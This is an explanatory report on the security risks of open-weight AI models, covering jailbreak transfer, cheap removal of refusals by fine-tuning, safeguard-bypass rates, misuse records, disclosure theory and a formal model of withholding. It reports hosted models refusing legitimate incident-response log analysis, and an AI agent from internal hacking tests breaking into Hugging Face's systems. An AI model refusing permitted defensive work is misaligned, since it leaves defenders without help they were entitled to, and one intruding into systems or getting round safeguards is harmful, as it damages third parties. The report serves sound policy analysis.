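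Zou and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's models were vulnerable to the transferred attacks because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Later work supports this. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that an attack carries over more often when it is strong on the original model and when the two models represent text in similar ways. Training the open model on the closed model's harmless answers also made attacks carry over more often. If Chinese developers have distilled American models, as US officials allege, their open models may be unusually useful for developing attacks on the American ones, though nobody has shown this.

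Attacks prepared on small open models have worked less well against newer hosted models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks hidden in images, and *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks in text.

| Paper | Open model used for practice | Hosted target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco, up to 13 billion weights | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up to 84% |
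| | | PaLM-2 | 66% |
| | | Claude | 2.1% |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

The papers used different requests and scoring methods, so the rates show only a rough trend. The image attack was almost useless against both hosted models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often when the attack was used than when it wasn't. The text attack worked better, but still less often on the hosted models than on two small open ones, where it succeeded 41% and 44% of the time. These results may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. The image researchers attributed their weak results to the size gap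 between their practice model and the target models, and they lacked the computing power to practise on anything larger.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) states that no method limited to prompts and answers can produce a universal attack that works on large leading models. A universal attack is one text that unlocks almost any harmful request. If so, open weights gave attackers something they could not otherwise get. But an attacker who needs only one forbidden answer can often get it by rewording the question, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5.

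Zou and colleagues' work is also an example of what supporters of open release want. Outsiders used published weights to find a serious weakness and told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before telling the public. The companies could then change their hosted models, and the lower rates since then are consistent with such changes. The researchers also published their code, which let anyone repeat the attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether the same effect could help defenders, since a prompt that tricks a large model may also trick a small one that screens its requests.

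Criminals have also attacked the computers on which people run models. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers seem to have exploited the way owners set up their systems rather than anything learned from published weights.

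### Why refusals do not survive

The argument is stronger for repurposing, because attackers can train the model to do what they want without having to find a flaw.

A language model learns most of what it knows early in training, from trillions of words of text. Its developer then trains it to refuse certain requests. This later training changes when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it, so further training can undo the refusals without teaching the model the dangerous subject. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused.

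Tse and colleagues note that a model can even lose its refusals by accident when someone fine-tunes it on ordinary data for a harmless purpose. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Such techniques can at most increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to remove them.

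Removing the safeguards from openly released models has so far been cheap. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the agency's 2024 report, cites 2023 work in which researchers removed them from a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its performance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), an article on tests by Anthropic, reports a cost of about $1,200 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a vastly more capable model from 2026, which is trivial compared with the cost of training such a model.

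An attacker may not need to pay even that. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing the weights evidently achieved little.

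These safeguards matter because the model is good at hacking. In a test of building complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

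Anthropic sells a competing product and had publicly argued that such models were dangerous, so its judgement that the safeguards were not "meaningful" deserves some caution. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can use the published weights to check the GLM-5.3 figures. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the same abilities help defenders.

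### OpenAI trains its own model for misuse

Before 2025, developers who published weights usually reported how often their model refused unsafe requests. This is not very informative when anyone can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could, then measured how dangerous the model had become.

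The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To play this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

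The main comparison was with o3, a leading OpenAI model available only as a hosted service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training worked fairly well in biology. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and scored lower on the other three. On another four tests, which OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

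The training hardly improved the model's hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and all the models, including o3, scored 0% in simulated computer networks unless the testers gave them hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, and OpenAI released it. The researchers did not give rival open models the same hostile training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and a real attacker might find a better method, so the tests could have understated the danger. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted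 to release.

Scoring below o3 did not mean scoring below every OpenAI model that the public could use. OpenAI had released another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025 and treated it as High risk in biology.

The hacking result became outdated quickly. Weak general skills had held gpt-oss back, and developers have improved those skills a great deal. By July 2026 Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a whole network attack, though in a different simulation. A worst-case test measures one model at one time, so each new release needs its own test.

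Wallace and colleagues also pointed out that a series of open models can reach a dangerous level even if every release passes a marginal-risk test, because each model may be only slightly better than the last. They recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it by filtering, which means removing dangerous documents from the training data before training. Anyone who then removes the refusals gets a model that complies with dangerous requests but has less of the knowledge needed to answer them.

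Casper and colleagues describe several experiments in which filtering training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and a small amount of later fine-tuning did not easily restore it. In one experiment, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

The experiments suggest that filtering works better when a developer removes material on an entire field rather than only a niche topic. Filtering does not give a model lasting good behaviour, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests. It may also be poorly suited to preventing misuse for hacking, because people learn to attack and defend computers from much the same material.

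OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was disappointing. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cuts mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not had the same cuts. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests, perhaps because half of a large dataset is enough to learn from.

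Filtering a model's training data protects best against someone with little money and little knowledge, who downloads the model, removes its refusals and asks for help. It protects much less against someone who can give the model the missing information. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology-trained model came from removing refusals and giving it a web browser, and a model that can search the web can read documents that its developer left out of its training.

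A skilled group can also restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave an example in a comment that the NTIA quoted. Within a month of the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not themselves a weapon, but the episode showed how quickly outsiders can extend a published model into an area its developer had chosen to avoid.

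### The record of real misuse

The best-documented harm comes from image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. The news site Transformer reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians. In these cases, people adapted published models for uses that the developers of mainstream image models generally forbid, and harmed real victims.

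For language models, there is better evidence that versions without safeguards are available than that attackers use them. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. The site's rules forbid models designed to break into systems, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. People who test their own companies' security may well want such a model.

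Reports of actual misuse are often tentative. The NTIA wrote in 2024 that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. If true, the allegations show that a licence cannot stop a foreign state.

The record of misuse is much fuller for hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators were suspected state-sponsored groups, ordinary criminals, spyware companies and propagandists. Basu (2026) reported in *Anthropic report* that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. Another operation, apparently linked to Russia, used it for espionage against Ukraine, according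 to *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026). Other users built fake dating apps to defraud people and surveillance systems to identify dissidents.

Models with secret weights are still misused. But the number of known cases does not show that hosted models are more dangerous than downloaded ones. Anthropic found these operations because it could see what its users were doing, while nobody sees what people do with a downloaded model. If investigators caught one in five serious misuses of hosted models and one in a hundred of downloaded ones, equal amounts of misuse would produce twenty times as many known cases for hosted models. The real detection rates are unknown, and so is the real ratio. Bengio and colleagues likewise found many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but little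 systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The more useful difference between the two records is what happened after someone noticed a problem. Anthropic stopped the activity it found, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with the authorities where appropriate. Hugging Face could only remove a modified model from its own site.

### What novices and well-resourced groups gain

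A claim that a model "helps attackers" is hard to test until someone specifies which attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often don't, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a great deal of technical skill and money, so its results are little evidence of what someone with little of either could do.

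Removing a model's safeguards helps novices only if its advice then helps them make more progress. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on this from a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

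The trial is good evidence against a large effect at that time, because it measured people's practical work rather than a model's answers. The NTIA pointed out in 2024 that information may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, since someone still has to produce the agent with real equipment. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If the two groups were about equal in size and half of one succeeded, the other group's success rate would have had to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the trial did not test how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

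Some people who seek help are probably not novices. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's report in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone who applies for research funding has probably worked in a laboratory. The applicant may have had a legitimate purpose, and the developer of a hosted model can at least ask about it.

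Hacking is different because the model can do much of the work itself. Anthropic said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require advanced skills and that even one person can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a similar worry among security researchers about GLM-5.2, which rivalled leading hosted models and cost roughly half as much to run.

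But novices can't easily run the most capable open models on their own. Tse and colleagues argue in their framework that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework, has an interest in that conclusion. The framework also describes an important exception, which is that one skilled person can modify a model and share the result with many others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, likewise told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that ready-made versions without safeguards on a popular website are available to everyone. Anyone who rents a server can run one without knowing how to fine-tune it.

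The main gain for an organised criminal group or a state may be privacy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercrime back, so an exploit-writing test understates the danger. A group running its own model could manage teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, with no company watching. Anthropic's misuse report supports part of this. Its investigators, drawing on experience with hosted models, thought AI helped attackers more by making whole operations faster and broader than by finding new exploits.

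A state with its own AI developers gains less from public release, since it could train a capable model itself. A state or group that has money and hackers but no AI developers probably gains the most. It can afford the hardware, knows how to use the model's answers and has good reason to avoid an American company's monitoring.

### A capability shown in tests is not harm done

Supporters of open release object that much of this evidence shows what a model could do rather than what anyone has done with it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raised this objection about GLM-5.3 on 6 October 2026. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought the lack of attributed attacks weakened the case for banning open models.

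The objection has force because an exploit in a test environment faces no defenders, while a criminal still has to choose a target, get in and make money without being caught. Forecasts of disaster also have a poor record so far. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from September 2026, treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as something that has not yet happened.

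Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Misuse is even harder to detect with downloaded models because nobody monitors them. The victim of a break-in sees the damage and perhaps some of the attacker's code, but usually can't tell which model wrote it.

A month with no reported attack is strong evidence that criminals have not used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack only if such attacks are easy to trace to the model. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that criminals had or had not used it this way, and that investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model within a month only 10% of the time. Hearing of no such attack should lower that person's estimate from 50% to about 47%. If investigators could trace 90% of attacks, the estimate would fall to about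 9%. Tracing is probably hard when criminals run the model on their own servers.

Hidden use can explain why no attacks have been traced to GLM-5.3, but serious damage on a large scale could not stay hidden for long. A large rise in successful cyberattacks would appear in police reports and insurance claims, even if no one could say which model was responsible. Investigators also learned that open image models had become the usual tools for synthetic abuse imagery, even though nobody monitors those models either.

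## Whom withholding a model delays

Publishing a model can help both the people who look for its flaws and the people who misuse it. If the developer keeps the weights secret, both groups lose a tool and look for another. Whether withholding makes anyone safer depends largely on which group finds a substitute first and how they use it.

### Risk compared with what

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that most warnings about open models had skipped this comparison. They focused on marginal risk, the measure the NTIA later used, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. If a model can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen but a public website can too, the model's marginal risk may be close to zero.

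Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

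Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of other people. People were making such images long before open image models existed, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and using a fine-tuned model took little skill and often only a laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model.

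Later evidence has undercut the judgement about software. By October 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had found previously unknown flaws in a popular browser with very little supervision. The judgement also depended on Kapoor and colleagues' explicit assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. Withholding models can make that assumption false if it shuts out defenders who have no alternative.

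How much a new open model that can write exploits adds depends on what it is compared with. It adds a great deal compared with search engines alone, but may add almost nothing compared with last month's open model. Kapoor and colleagues also said that people could not use their method to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

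### Older analyses of disclosure

Security specialists had argued about a similar problem for decades. Programmers tend to believe that secrecy is a poor defence, while soldiers believe that revealing information gets people killed. The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each group is right. In an early draft, he observed that a military base does not reveal where its booby traps are, but a software developer often has to reveal a great deal about its code before other people will trust it.

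Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire explained the difference between software and military bases mainly by how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap works best the first time. If attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and with little effort, they will learn what is hidden, and secrecy will no longer protect it much. Attackers can probe firewalls and mass-market programs in this way.

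The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it (Aitel 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). This distinction fits the difference between open-weight and hosted AI models fairly well.

Publishing a capable model's weights probably belongs in the information-sharing cell of Swire's scheme, since it helps both attackers and defenders a lot. The scheme gives the least guidance in that cell. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that the scheme is only "semi-mathematical", with rankings of high and low instead of numbers. When the benefits to attackers and defenders are both ranked high, the scheme doesn't show which is greater.

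Swire did argue that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when no one can order them all to install a defence. Hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers facing AI-assisted hacking fit this description. But the case for open source also assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, and even for ordinary software that is doubtful. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and made them more likely to begin soon after the report.

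#### Why AI might differ from software

AI researchers took up the argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 and held back its largest version for fear of mass-produced fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Other researchers defended immediate publication with arguments taken from computer security, including that attackers would get the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

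Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought these arguments from software security were weaker when applied to AI. Disclosing a software flaw often helps because a programmer can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. AI misuse often exploits a social habit instead. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be changed quickly. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which would involve surveillance and false alarms.

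They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the benefits to science and the economy, so this was not an argument for secrecy overall. Their argument is also weaker for AI that attacks computers, because a patch can fix the software flaw. Someone still has to write the patch, though, and that was the bottleneck in Anthropic's scanning programme.

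Two of their ideas apply directly to withholding a model. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The second is a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, which contains the people who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. They noted that publishing weights particularly helps people who lack the money to train a model.

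Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, they could all publish without taking responsibility. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a profession that can set common rules, but a single government cannot command foreign laboratories, so it has to give more weight to what they will do.

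### A model of who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) quantifies counterfactual possession. Its formal model starts with a laboratory deciding whether to publish a powerful AI model it already has. If the laboratory withholds it, other people look for a substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for their task. They might train one, steal one, copy a hosted model by distillation, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release.

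Each group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ (lambda), so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey uses λS for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and λD for defenders scattered across many organisations. In the paper's baseline case, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for those routes.

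Commey assumes that the chance of success in the next month stays the same however long a group has already searched. A group's chance of still having no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Publishing the model gives everyone access at once, so it makes a difference only to those who would still have been without. If q is how useful the model is to a group, release adds

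q × e^(−λt)

to the capability that the group can expect to have at time t.

This example uses a one-year horizon and assumes the model is equally useful to both sides (q = 1). Without release, adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within the year, so release adds e^(−0.95), or about 0.39. Defenders have a 50% chance, so release adds e^(−0.70), or about 0.50. Withholding the model would therefore set defenders back more than it would adversaries.

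Different rates can easily reverse this result. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes slowly, at a rate of 0.2, and defenders find them quickly, at 1.5. After a year, release has added about 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders, a ratio of 3.7 to one. This example might describe a well-protected industry facing poorly connected criminals.

| Case, after one year | λS | λD | Usefulness to adversaries and defenders | Gain to adversaries | Gain to defenders |
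|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them. At the baseline rates, adversaries gain more within the year if the model is more than about 28% more useful to them than to defenders. Commey's baseline makes it about 16% more useful to them, so defenders gain slightly more, 0.47 to 0.43.

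#### Attackers who have no substitute

In the mathematical model, low-skilled attackers gain the most from release. A person who can't train an AI model, steal one or buy access through a criminal contact has a rate close to zero. Since e^0 is 1, release gives that person nearly the whole value of the AI model, compared with 0.39 of it for sophisticated adversaries. Withholding delays low-skilled attackers most because they have no other way to get access.

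Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in the hands of either group of attackers. At the baseline rates, release would then add 0.50 units of good and 0.39 + 1 = 1.39 units of harm. If low-skilled attackers could do only a tenth as much harm with the model, the total harm would be 0.39 + 0.1 = 0.49, almost equal to the good. The result therefore depends on how much damage unskilled people can do with a strong model, which the formula doesn't give. The laboratory trial described earlier is evidence against a large effect in biology, but it did not test hacking.

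Someone with no skill at all may have no substitute for the model but also no idea what to do with it, in which case q is small as well. The largest gains should go to people in the Goldilocks zone slightly above that level, who can follow instructions and rent a server but could not build anything comparable.

Some defenders also lack a substitute for a withheld model. Commey treats defenders as one population with one rate, but a bank with a security department can search for flaws better than a rural hospital can. The hospital would gain nearly the full value of the model from its release, if it has someone who can use it.

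### Which policy comes out best

To judge a policy, Commey adds up its benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones. The benefits include some unrelated to security, such as privacy and competition. Open release also counts as a one-time harm because nobody can recall the copies. Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, recording which policy came out best each time, and repeated the comparison with narrower and wider ranges for the inputs.

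| Policy | Best in, with the main ranges | Best in, with the wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the forces interact and did not estimate them from data. The 43.6% is therefore the share of cases within the chosen ranges in which publishing with safeguards was best, not the probability that publishing is right. Keeping the model restricted was best in only 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges, but in 32.3% with the wide ranges. Someone who wanted a particular answer could shift the results substantially toward it by choosing the ranges.

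Restricted access was best in 2.5% of cases when misuse by low-skilled attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Faster substitution by adversaries had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Larger assumed benefits of openness produced a bigger drop, from 31.5% to 6.5%. Commey varied the size of those benefits but not how the release options ranked on them, so open release always scores at least as high as restricted access on this measure. The first row of the table is less reliable if that ranking is wrong.

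Publishing with safeguards also does surprisingly well, given how easily people remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter 62% of casual users' misuse in the baseline case. That figure looks high, given that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has already removed. If casual users download one of those, releasing a model with safeguards becomes much like releasing it with minimal restrictions, which did worst.

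Commey's clearest result is that an adversary with an adequate substitute, such as a state with its own strong model, loses nothing when an American company withholds one, while defenders may lose a good deal. Withholding can then be justified only by what it prevents other people from doing.

The model also assumes that the two groups search independently, which real releases contradict. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, attackers and defenders got it on the same day. If most substitutes arrive like this, the two rates differ mainly because one group has extra routes, such as theft, or because the other is not allowed to use what is available. For example, an American agency that is forbidden to buy Chinese models has a lower rate than a criminal who ignores the rule.

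Companies have commercial reasons to release or withhold a model, so their preferences are not good evidence about which is safer. Commey points out that restricted access protects a laboratory's subscription income whether or not it delays any attacker. Open release can likewise help a company undercut a rival while strangers bear the harm from misuse.

### How far open models are behind

Nobody has measured λS or λD. The closest measurement is the lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability, which limits how long withholding can delay people who rely on published weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government institute AISI in July 2026, put this lag at four to seven months for hacking. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

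On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because they came from only a few simulations. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

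The estimate came just after a large jump in closed models' hacking ability, in April 2026, and the testers did not know whether open models would match it as quickly. Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published on 23 July, were mixed. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

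The Decoder judged that these results fitted the pattern of a four-to-seven-month lag. Firmer evidence came in the autumn, when Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Claude Mythos Preview, one of the April models, at building browser exploits. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by early September, so the lag on that one ability was about five months or less.

In Commey's terms, an average wait of four to seven months roughly means that substitutes arrive at a rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, far above both baseline rates. After a year, withholding a closed model would deny only 5% to 18% of its value to someone who can use whatever is published. Commey warns against treating the wait for a release as the wait for a usable substitute, because a release date shows when a file appeared, not when a particular hospital or gang had it working. The rate also depends on other developers continuing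 to publish. If every country limited open release, substitutes would arrive more slowly and withholding a model would delay users for longer.

In five months, a company that knows what is coming can install updates and tighten access. Overstretched open-source maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow its bug reports, may need longer.

#### What it costs to run a model

Publishing a model doesn't help people who can't afford to run it. Running each model up to the institute's limit in the simulated attack cost roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse value than its figure suggests, because it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model seven months older. Short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved allow a fairer comparison, and on these V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Opus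 4.5. These figures use developers' advertised prices, though AISI ran the open models through other providers. They also exclude the cost of everything else an attack requires, such as first getting into the network.

Low prices help both attackers and defenders who were short of money. But these prices are for models run on someone else's servers, where the host may be able to see what users are doing. An attacker who wants privacy, or a defender with confidential records, needs their own hardware capable of running the model.

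That is a serious obstacle for Kimi K3. Moonshot, which published the weights on 27 July 2026, recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, but people quickly managed with fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, the project behind a popular program for running models, reports serving it on 16 chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes another user doing the same with two machines, each holding eight Nvidia H200 chips, after one program failed to load the weights and another worked.

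Kimi K3 is hard to run on much less hardware because its 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits (half a byte) each, take up about 1.4 terabytes. One of those machines has only about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so holding the weights takes two, which together have about 2.3. A state, a large company or a rich criminal group could buy hardware like this, but anyone else would have to rent it. Publishing the weights changes little for a small hospital or a lone hacker until someone produces a smaller version.

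### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. To work out what the agent had done, the company's staff first tried using leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

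The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the company's credentials left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) later reported, citing a fuller account by Hugging Face, that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

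This is a real case of the effect Commey describes. The defenders had paid access to better models but could not use them for the task, while the attacker faced no such restriction. Any estimate of how fast defenders find a substitute should count refusals like these as a delay, even when the model is nominally open to everyone. The case also shows that a substitute need only be good enough for the job. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it could still read a log.

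The attacker's model was not open, so the incident is not simply a case of closed models failing and an open one succeeding. Hugging Face did not know at first what had powered the intruder. OpenAI then disclosed that the intrusion had come from its own internal tests of hacking ability, which it ran with reduced safeguards, and in August it named an unreleased research model as the main cause. Publishing that model's weights would not have prevented the break-in, and ordinary customers' access to hosted models did not cause it.

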